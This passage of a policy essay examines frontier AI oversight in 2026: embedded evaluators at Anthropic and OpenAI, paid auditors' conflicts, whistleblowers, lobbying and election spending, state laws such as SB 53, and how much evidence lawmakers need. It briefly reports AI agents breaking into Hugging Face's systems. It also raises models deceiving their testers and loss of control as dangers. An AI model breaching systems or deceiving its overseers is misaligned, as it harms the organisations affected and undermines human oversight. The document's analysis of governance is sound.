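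Anthropic was the first to deliver, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had started work. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices. It gives newer partners less generous terms, but may later move one of them, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, to a higher tier of access.

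OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a non-profit that studies how models behave, described its terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and said that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research described its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in other statements, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

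| Evaluator and developer | Team or period | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | Most of what Anthropic's risk teams see, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it may question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of one chapter | Material on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
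| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Its own report, with redactions, and no results about internal-only models |

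The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, since the main model in the Hugging Face incident was internal. If Transluce found something similar, it could tell a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but could not publish the result. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team and decides on any request for more access. Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which is useful because a documented refusal lets readers draw the kind of inference from silence that Grossman and Milgrom described.

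METR's work at OpenAI will cover the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, and METR will set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be narrower than METR had proposed (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). Goodfire's role looks more like contract research, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

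Critics compared all this with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz is glad that the pilots are happening with credible partners, but concludes that they don't meet the promise. He seems right on both points. Anthropic has come much closer with METR, but that arrangement is also voluntary for Anthropic.

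SE Gyges (2026), who writes about AI, doubts that METR can check Anthropic at all. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to the companies and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Amodei had cited bank supervisors as a precedent, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work in the same research centre as METR.

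Money is probably a smaller problem for METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Its staff can also do useful work without formal power. For an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received unredacted internal documents and interviewed key employees, so it could point out weak reasoning that a reader of the public version would have missed. Anthropic can ignore such criticism, but it can't easily deny that the criticism was made once it is published.

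### Auditors whom the developer pays

Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive the loss of one customer, but a partner that hopes to sell more work with Anthropic's models has a reason to soften its criticism.

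Credit ratings show how outside checks can go wrong. Bond issuers usually choose and pay the agency that rates their bonds, so an agency that is too strict may lose business to a more lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their highest ratings to many mortgage-backed securities that later collapsed. AI evaluators are in a weaker position because the developer they examine also controls the only copy of much of the evidence.

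Enron, an energy company, collapsed in 2001 after its auditor had approved misleading accounts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. At listed companies, a board committee independent of the managers now hires the auditor. The auditor may not sell the same client most kinds of consulting, and a public board inspects auditors' work. Gyges suspects that METR's staff would often have to recuse themselves under accountants' independence rules. But accountants have detailed standards to audit against, which AI evaluators are still writing for their own field.

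Changing who picks and pays the auditor can make a large difference. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. When plants chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit, although it was typically higher. For some plants, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. Auditors of AI developers face similar incentives, but the result may not carry over in full, because judging whether an AI system will deceive its developer is much harder than measuring pollution.

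American legislators have mostly avoided the question by not requiring audits. California's legislators added a duty to hire an outside evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it from the final text, according to CSIS. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual outside audits from 2028, and a pending Michigan bill would require outside audits too. Under the Illinois law, a developer might replace its auditor, but it can't cancel the audit. If the developer still picks and pays the auditor, though, the auditor has the same conflict of interest as a rating agency paid by the companies it rates.

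Two California bills of 2025 would have regulated the people who check AI systems. SB 813, in an early version, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries and damage. Developers would have had a strong incentive to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. The main protection against this was the attorney general's power to revoke a body's designation. AB 1405, a more modest bill, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. A register of that kind can't make an auditor more willing to criticise a developer, but it would make it harder for an auditor with a bad record to find new clients. If Illinois or another state combined it with random assignment and a common fund,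 developers would have much less influence over their auditors.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can report a danger without an invitation from the company, and they have usually seen more than any visitor. They can also solve Dye's problem, because even if an employee reveals only that a test took place, the company can no longer claim it has nothing to report. But nobody pays whistleblowers for the work, and they may lose their jobs. They also see only their own part of the company and may misunderstand the rest, so an authority has to check their claims as well.

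In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Even so, an employee who reads about the case may well decide to say less to evaluators.

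Under the terms of OpenAI's pilots, an employee can't report a problem to Apollo in confidence. Apollo may talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, they have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, though OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. A company has some reason to want this restriction, since a casual remark may be wrong. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

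The law protects only some of these people. New York's RAISE Act doesn't protect whistleblowers, and SB 53 probably doesn't protect an employee who talks to an embedded evaluator, even when the company invited the evaluator in. Legislators could easily correct this by adding recognised evaluators to the list of people an employee may safely tell, and by letting those evaluators pass a serious warning to the attorney general without the developer's consent.

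## When informing lawmakers becomes influencing them

Few lawmakers have time to read a system card or an evaluator's report in full. They need someone to explain it, and a large company can afford to send an expert. That expert may say nothing false and still choose the facts that make one policy look best.

When a company makes a claim, a lawmaker can ask whether the company has shared the data behind it, whether acting on it would hurt the company in any way, whether the company has published it, and whether a rival or critic could respond to it before the vote. The claim may be true even if every answer is no, but the lawmaker would then have only the company's word for it.

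### From private briefings to campaign advertisements

Private briefings, like those Jack Clark gave in Washington in 2024, can warn lawmakers of a danger before anyone else knows about it. Claims made in them are also the hardest to correct, because rivals and critics don't hear them. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed policy experts about such contacts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). One said elected officials "kind of have to meet with" lobbyists, since refusing looks like a snub.

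When a company's employee testifies at a hearing, critics can at least hear the claims and reply. But a former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing where former officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime represented a cryptocurrency exchange. They gave Congress helpful information mixed with points that suited their employer, and a listener who knew less than they did would have struggled to separate the two.

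American agencies also invite written comments on planned rules, and usually publish them. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments from 40 federal consultations on AI and used a language model to extract the sources each one cited. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

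This is embarrassing for companies that call for evidence-based policy. It also counts against the fear that businesses use consultations to overwhelm regulators with technical papers. But a developer's most valuable contribution may be its own test results, which need no citation, and Tran and colleagues excluded reports attached to comments. Comments may also have less effect than commenters hope. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that when an agency mentioned a comment, it left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time.

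Policy frameworks are mostly advocacy, but companies usually publish them, so critics can respond. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) responded to OpenAI's blueprint by pointing out that its provisions on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term "severe risk", which OpenAI hadn't defined. OpenAI also wanted CAISI to develop missing tests with the companies it would be measuring.

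Companies sometimes supply the wording as well. OpenAI's reply to a White House consultation (Lehane, 2025) allows officials to reuse its contents "without attribution". Anthropic has drafted a federal bill. Such drafts can help officials avoid technical mistakes, but if an agency copies a company's sentences without saying so, later readers won't know that an interested party wrote them.

Company-funded research can contain good evidence, but the funding affects which questions academics study. Academics who need large models often depend on companies for computing power. A company can also support scholars who already agree with it, without changing anyone's mind. In the comments that Tran and colleagues examined, businesses cited their own research less often than universities cited theirs. When businesses did cite their own work, 64% of the citations were to papers that had not yet passed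 peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, and a preprint can be sound.

Lawmakers learn almost nothing about AI from campaign advertising. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), an industry-backed group planned advertisements about subjects such as the economy and immigration, and those advertisements might not mention AI.

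### Lobbying as a subsidy

In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue that lobbyists mainly give policy information, political intelligence and labour to legislators who already agree with them, rather than buying votes or changing minds. They compare this help to a matching grant because it adds to work the legislator is willing to do anyway.

Suppose a state senator divides 100 hours of staff time equally between AI and housing, and a competent AI bill takes 80 hours to write. Her staff would spend 50 hours on the bill and fail to finish it. If a lobby group adds an hour of expert work for each of theirs, the total reaches 100 hours, which is enough to finish the bill without anyone buying her vote or changing her mind. The same offer would achieve nothing with a colleague whose staff spend no time on AI, so the group has good reason to concentrate on its allies.

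With 200 hours of staff time, the senator could have written the bill without the group. Thinly staffed legislatures therefore depend most on outside help, especially in a technical field. Hall and Miler apply the same idea to legislators who supervise government agencies. Intervening in an agency's decision takes a lot of effort, and legislators usually have little capacity and weak incentives to do it, so lobbyists do some of the work for them.

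Serlin and You (2026) write that much of the evidence on lobbying conflicts with the older view that groups trade favours for policy. The subsidy theory fits AI policy quite well, but the kind of influence it describes is harder to detect. A journalist who looks for changed votes may find none, even though only one side's bills got written.

Advocacy groups that want strict rules also help their allies, but with fewer people. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023. Companies can also help pay for technical posts inside government. The former staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that more technical expertise sometimes made congressional offices less likely to pursue the most extreme forms of regulation. This could be because experts spot unworkable ideas, or because they have absorbed the industry's assumptions.

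### The evidence for regulatory capture

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, with congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most interviewees were in the United States, and the rest were in the EU and Britain. The researchers did not approach anyone who was then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They count industry influence as regulatory capture only if it produces a policy that harms the public interest, so a company that persuades a legislature to pass a good law does not meet their definition.

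| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Claiming that regulation would lose an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for university laboratories |
| Information management | 9 | Disclosing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
| Status | 7 | Treating only the engineers who build models as experts |
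| Media capture | 7 | Reaching policymakers through news coverage |

Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, but a majority worried that capture might lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against their competitors, and one of them, an economist, thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars.

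The table shows which channels the experts considered important, not how much each channel changed policy. The sample was small, and the interviewer showed the experts a list of channels before asking which mattered. The experts also named 14 goals for AI regulation, so they might have disagreed about whether a particular law was captured even if they agreed on every fact. Only four of them considered donations and gifts important, but they spoke before the AI industry began spending heavily on elections.

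To reduce industry's influence, Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding for AI research and policy work, stricter transparency and ethics requirements, better access for civil society, and procedural safeguards. If Hall and Deardorff are right, the proposals on expertise and funding seem the most promising, because they would give legislators another source of skilled labour. Rules on gifts would do little to limit lobbyists who gain influence mainly by supplying well-drafted amendments.

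Later studies differ on how serious the problem is. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) describe AI companies' control of the narrative and of regulation as a significant threat to the rule of law, and accuse governments of complicity. Tran and colleagues found little sign that public comments alone let businesses capture regulators. These findings are compatible because public comments are where companies have the least advantage. Tran and colleagues believe that industry has far more influence through lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

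### Who gained from the changes to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Anthropic and OpenAI responded differently to California's SB 53, one of the two main state disclosure laws. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. OpenAI (2025) had written to Newsom in August, warning that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. It asked him to harmonise California's rules with national and emerging global standards by treating developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

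Meta announced $20 million for its own political committee in California. It is less clear what changes Meta wanted in the legislative text, and Google's requests are even harder to trace. Large companies can leave such work to trade associations. A congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues said these associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. *AI companies policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, gives its author's impression that companies oppose regulation more in private than in public. The overview relies on public information, so it can't prove this.

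Both bills became less demanding for large developers because each state dropped its plan to require outside checks, and New York also cut the fines. OpenAI got a small part of what it had requested, since California may accept an equivalent federal standard only for incident reports.

The large developers gained most, since they can use nearly the same documents in both states and neither state makes them hire an auditor. Anthropic had a further advantage because it already published much of what the laws require, so it had to change little, while rivals that published less had to change more. The former staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law for this reason. Small developers lost little, because most of the duties don't apply to them. The public gained promises that a state can enforce, but no independent check on whether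 companies keep them.

None of this proves that any company got the audits removed. Legislators may have worried about the cost or the shortage of qualified auditors. OpenAI has since supported the Illinois law that requires outside audits. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026) reports that this pleasantly surprised Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that often criticises the company. Chris Lehane calls the company's approach "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar laws until they form a national standard, which Congress can then make federal.

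Lehane now lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws OpenAI has supported, but doesn't say when its support began. This claim is hard to reconcile with the August letter. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (June 2026) reported that OpenAI still thought only the federal government should regulate AI.

### Political spending on both sides

Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act as a New York legislator, ran for Congress in 2026 and became the main target of the AI industry's election spending. Most of the money came through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on federal elections. One network of super PACs, Leading the Future, wants a single, light set of federal rules, while another, Public First, wants stricter oversight.

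| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main named donors | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Funds raised by late September 2026 | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spent on Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
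| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The fundraising totals come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), and the spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Over the whole election cycle, Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million, and Brockman and his wife $50 million, mostly to help Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). These totals probably overlap with the money Leading the Future raised. Meta planned to spend another $65 million on state contests, including money for its California committee.

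Leading the Future's success rate is a poor measure of its power, because many of its candidates held safe seats. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Bores lost his primary even though his supporters' network spent nearly twice as much as his opponents'. Leading the Future also lost some support because of the victory. OpenAI's employees protested, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million.

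The spending may matter more to legislators who watched the race than to Bores. A state senator considering an AI bill now knows that writing one can attract $8 million in hostile advertising. She also knows that voters may reward her, since Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a seat in Congress with Public First's help. But opponents of regulation have an easier task, because most bills need 60 votes in the U.S. Senate, as a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the election. A group that wants no law needs only 41 senators on its side.

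Both companies keep some formal distance from this money. Anthropic stipulated that its donation to a non-profit linked to Public First could not be spent on elections, Sledge reports. The condition limits the network less than it seems to, because the donation can cover other costs and free other donors' money for campaigns. OpenAI says it is independent of Leading the Future, but its global policy chief reportedly helped conceive the group.

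### OpenAI's call for mandatory national rules

OpenAI's position on regulation has changed more than once. Leading AI companies used to plead for regulation and warn of dangers. Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) observed that by March 2025 they were talking about growth and beating China. On 9 September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before the end of the session.

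Lehane wanted the rules to depend on what a model can do and to cover only the few laboratories with the most capable systems. The rules would include common tests, independent assessments, cybersecurity requirements, incident reports and shared measures of how close AI is to improving itself without people. He also wrote that a company should put safety first if it can't meet certain safety standards without slowing the growth of capabilities.

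He endorsed four California bills on the same day. OpenAI had previously lobbied against some of them, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. All four had already passed the legislature, so the endorsement came too late to affect the vote. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that Newsom signed two of them that Wednesday, SB 813 on independent assessors and AB 1405 on AI auditors.

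One of Lehane's proposals would require a company to notify another organisation promptly in writing if the company's model gets past that organisation's security without permission and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. OpenAI would probably have owed such a notice to Hugging Face, and perhaps to the Australian government over the Medicare portal. Because this specific duty would already have burdened OpenAI, proposing it is better evidence of sincerity than a general call for regulation.

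The call didn't produce a law that autumn. Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the election, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

### Two opposite accusations

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear to win regulations that would hurt start-ups. Critics close to the White House made a similar complaint after OpenAI's call. These complaints have a respectable theory behind them. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that established companies may welcome strict regulation because it keeps new competitors out. If a rule cost every company $5 million a year, OpenAI would hardly notice, but a start-up with $10 million in revenue might close.

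Amodei replied that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers and that SB 53 exempts smaller companies. OpenAI likewise says that federal rules should spare start-ups and shouldn't restrict open models, which anyone can download. The revenue threshold in SB 53 is strong evidence for the companies' position, at least for that law, because a company that mainly wanted to crush start-ups would have little reason to support a law that exempts most of them. Future legislators could lower the threshold, though, and a well-funded newcomer might cross it while still far behind the leaders.

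President Trump raised a different doubt in September 2026, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He also called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. His objection is hard to combine with Sacks's, because the leading companies can't be seeking a commercial advantage from strict rules that would ruin them.

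Accusations of capture can serve commercial interests too. The LessWrong post *Reverse regulatory capture* describes how an industry can use the phrase "regulatory capture" to oppose regulation it dislikes. Wei and colleagues also question whether some of these accusations are sincere, and mention Andreessen's investment firm as an example. Other industries could also capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central regulator, lists lawyers, health care companies and media companies among the groups whose interests AI threatens. These groups might use such a regulator to protect themselves.

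Other critics accuse the companies of asking for weak rules to avoid strong ones. Several experts interviewed in 2024 feared that voluntary policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, were setting the agenda for legislation. SB 53 partly supports this fear. The LessWrong overview describes SB 53 and the RAISE Act as too weak to make much difference, though it defers to experts who were more hopeful.

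Lehane answers that Congress should not let the perfect become "the enemy of the good", and that matching state laws to one another does not mean freezing them. Anthropic can point to the roughly $40 million it has given to a group campaigning for stricter oversight as evidence that it is not trying to keep rules weak.

The accusation that developers support weak rules to avoid stronger ones seems more plausible than the accusation about start-ups, especially against OpenAI. Its president financed a network that spent $8 million to defeat the legislator who wrote a modest disclosure law. But a company with that aim would probably oppose the next, stronger bill, and OpenAI supported audits in Illinois. Legislators could judge such accusations better if they published every amendment that a company requested in private. A developer that praised a bill in public while asking to remove its audit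 clause would then have to explain why.

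## How much evidence lawmakers need, and who must supply it

Lawmakers who distrust what lobbyists tell them can wait for better evidence. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, one reason he gave was that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Waiting makes sense if somebody is producing the evidence in the meantime and it arrives before the harm does, but lawmakers can't count on either with frontier AI.

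### Why waiting may not bring the evidence

The problem rests on three premises:

1. Legislators who write rules early may aim at the wrong danger, because nobody yet knows how the technology will do harm.
2. Legislators who write rules late may act after the harm, when many companies and customers already depend on the technology and will resist changing it.
3. The company best able to produce the evidence may lose by producing it, since a bad test result could lead to a lawsuit, a delay or a stricter law.

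If all three are true, choosing a better date for the law won't solve the problem. The legislature also has to decide who must produce the evidence and what happens if they don't.

In 1980, David Collingridge described the conflict between acting too early and acting too late, which scholars of technology now call the Collingridge dilemma. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that once a technology's harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". He still thought control was possible, and recommended making decisions that are easy to correct and keeping several technical options open so that society doesn't come to rely on one. By his standard, publishing a model's weights is among the riskiest decisions in AI because nobody can recall them, whereas a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers.

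The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, applies similar reasoning to AI and describes an "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Lawmakers who act too soon may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. The evidence is robust for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media, but for dangers that depend on future capabilities it comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

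The report itself illustrates the difficulty, because it covers evidence published before December 2025 and so missed Claude Mythos Preview and every incident of 2026. Its writers knew this could happen and had already published an update to the previous edition because, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, a yearly report couldn't keep up.

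Companies also have legal reasons to avoid finding out about dangers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice about an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw. The engineer thinks the email is helpful, but an opposing lawyer may later show it to a jury. A developer that tests thoroughly and records what it finds can therefore be in a worse legal position than one that tests carelessly.

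The Collingridge dilemma is more severe for some dangers than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article from before the current AI boom, finds that governments have done well with new technologies that cause familiar kinds of harm. A new factory may use an unfamiliar process, but officials know what sulphur dioxide does. Governments have had more trouble with newly discovered causes of harm, such as the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and with broad, loosely defined technologies, among which the article includes AI. But some of the dangers from AI are more familiar than others. Lawmakers probably need less new evidence to make rules about an agent that breaks into a company's computers, which is a familiar harm from a new technology, than about a model that learns to deceive the people who test it, where the cause of harm is also new.

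Some experts reject the idea that law must always lag behind technology. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of European specialists, asked whether the EU AI Act's risk-based approach would be future-proof as general-purpose models improved. About a third thought this likely, a quarter thought it unlikely, and the rest were neutral. One respondent said that regulation exists to set out a society's values, and that new technologies should adapt to them. This is a fair point about some rules. A legislature can make developers pay for damage their agents do without predicting how the damage will happen, but it needs that prediction to write a useful safety test.

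### Disclosure first, binding rules later

One answer is to make companies publish what they know and write stricter rules once the dangers are clearer. Dario Amodei defended this approach in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and explained why he no longer thinks it is enough.

Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but didn't know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A detailed law might therefore have created pointless paperwork and missed the most serious risks. He says Anthropic has seen this happen several times with its own Responsible Scaling Policy. When the company gives itself a rigid list of requirements, those that hardly matter can take up 95% of its compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. A company can rewrite its policy in a few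 weeks, but a legislature can't easily change a statute that quickly. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws in 2025, hoping that the information they produced would help legislators design narrower and better rules later.

Amodei now believes the risks are "clearly here". His main evidence is Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws. He proposes that qualified outsiders test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed.

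The evidence from Mythos is unusually good, because software makers can check whether a reported flaw in their product exists. Anthropic could exaggerate how much the flaws matter, but it would struggle to invent thousands of them. Only one of the four dangers has evidence of this kind. Amodei writes that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI may not be far behind. These are forecasts, and in 2024 he thought forecasts were too weak a basis for detailed rules. A compulsory test is a good way to find out whether the forecasts are right, as he could reply, but that is a better reason to require testing than to set any particular standard for passing.

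Events also didn't quite follow the plan, which was for disclosure laws to produce the evidence for stricter ones. Amodei called for stricter rules about six months before New York's disclosure law was due to take effect, because Anthropic's work on its own model had changed his mind. The plan had depended on a developer finding the danger and choosing to talk about it, as Anthropic did in this case.

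### Regulating companies in order to learn

A year before Amodei's essay, Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote that reducing uncertainty and disagreement about the risks is arguably the chief task of frontier AI regulation, at least for now. They want the law to apply to large developers as companies rather than to particular models, partly because this would give the government more information.

Some dangers don't come from any one model. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method that a developer had guarded badly. A disloyal employee might sabotage the systems that keep models under control, or the developer might quietly abolish an internal safety procedure. A law that requires information only about individual models would miss these dangers.

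A law that requires a report on every new model would also have to define "new model". Developers constantly adjust, combine and retrain their models, so such a law invites arguments about which changes count. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have a developer report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and on how it had looked for them. The developer might also have to report big decisions between those dates, whether or not anyone called the result a new model.

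Measuring computing power raises similar problems. If a training run fails and engineers restart it from a saved copy, lawmakers must decide whether the repeated work counts twice. They must also decide whether to count the computing power used to produce training data with another model. Two states could decide differently, and companies could arrange their training to stay just under a limit.

This approach suits the evidence problem well because regular reports would include models that a company uses only internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan also say that a sensible intermediate step might combine a model threshold with company-wide duties. SB 53 later did something close to this.

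But they deliberately leave open what the duties should be. The options they describe range from publishing information to the constant inspection that nuclear power stations receive, and they say they might disagree about the details. They say whom a government should question, but not how alarming the answers must be before it does more. They also admit that a law aimed at the largest companies would be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller ones, and that they have no very good solution. Evidence from the largest companies would still have some value then, because it would probably show officials what smaller companies could build a year or two later.

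### The dispute over evidence-based policy

*A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), by the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues, argues that legislators should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that would be hard to reverse. The group found "no solid evidence" behind the computing thresholds in President Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act. It also asked for research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with tools such as a search engine. If a model only repeats what is in a public textbook, restricting it won't make anyone much safer.

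The group wants governments to act now. It has since proposed that they encourage testing before release, make companies tell the public more about their safety practices, and track harm after release. It also wants to protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. Companies' terms of service often forbid people to bypass a model's safeguards, so a researcher who tries to measure how well those safeguards work risks a ban or a lawsuit. The group also suggests agreeing in advance which evidence would lead to which rule. People who disagree about whether or when a danger will arise could still agree on what to do if it does.

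Casper and colleagues worry about how other people use such arguments. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They set this beside a scientist's 1990 argument against climate policy and a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also complain that the 2024 statement by Bommasani's group didn't disclose five members' ties to AI and technology companies. The group later added a note saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming the affiliations.

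The comparison with tobacco is only a limited objection to calls for more evidence about frontier models. By 1965 researchers had studied large numbers of smokers and found that they died of lung cancer far more often than other people. In 2024 nobody had comparable data on deaths from frontier models. A call for more evidence that was unreasonable for cigarettes can therefore be reasonable for a danger that hasn't yet appeared, even when it comes from researchers with a financial interest.

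Casper and colleagues are more persuasive when they explain why the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers study what they can measure easily. Rare disasters also don't appear in the data until they happen; the space shuttle Challenger, for example, completed nine flights before the one that killed its crew.

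They conclude that the right amount of evidence depends on the type of rule. A substantive rule limits what a developer may do with its systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits a food company. A process rule governs how the developer works, as a requirement to label nutrition does for a food company. A lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule that would help supply that evidence.

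Lawmakers may need less evidence to require a report on a model than to block its release. Suppose a dangerous model would do $10 billion of damage. A reporting rule that costs $10 million and would help officials prevent a tenth of that damage, or $1 billion, is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1%. Holding the model back would prevent all the damage but cost $2 billion in lost benefits, so it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 20%. A lawmaker who puts the chance at 5% should require the report and allow the release. If the report then raises her estimate to 30%, she should hold the model back.

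Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would produce evidence, including registering models, reporting incidents, and letting courts compare one developer's safety documents with another's. In February 2025 they judged that the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States one, a government institute that studies AI.

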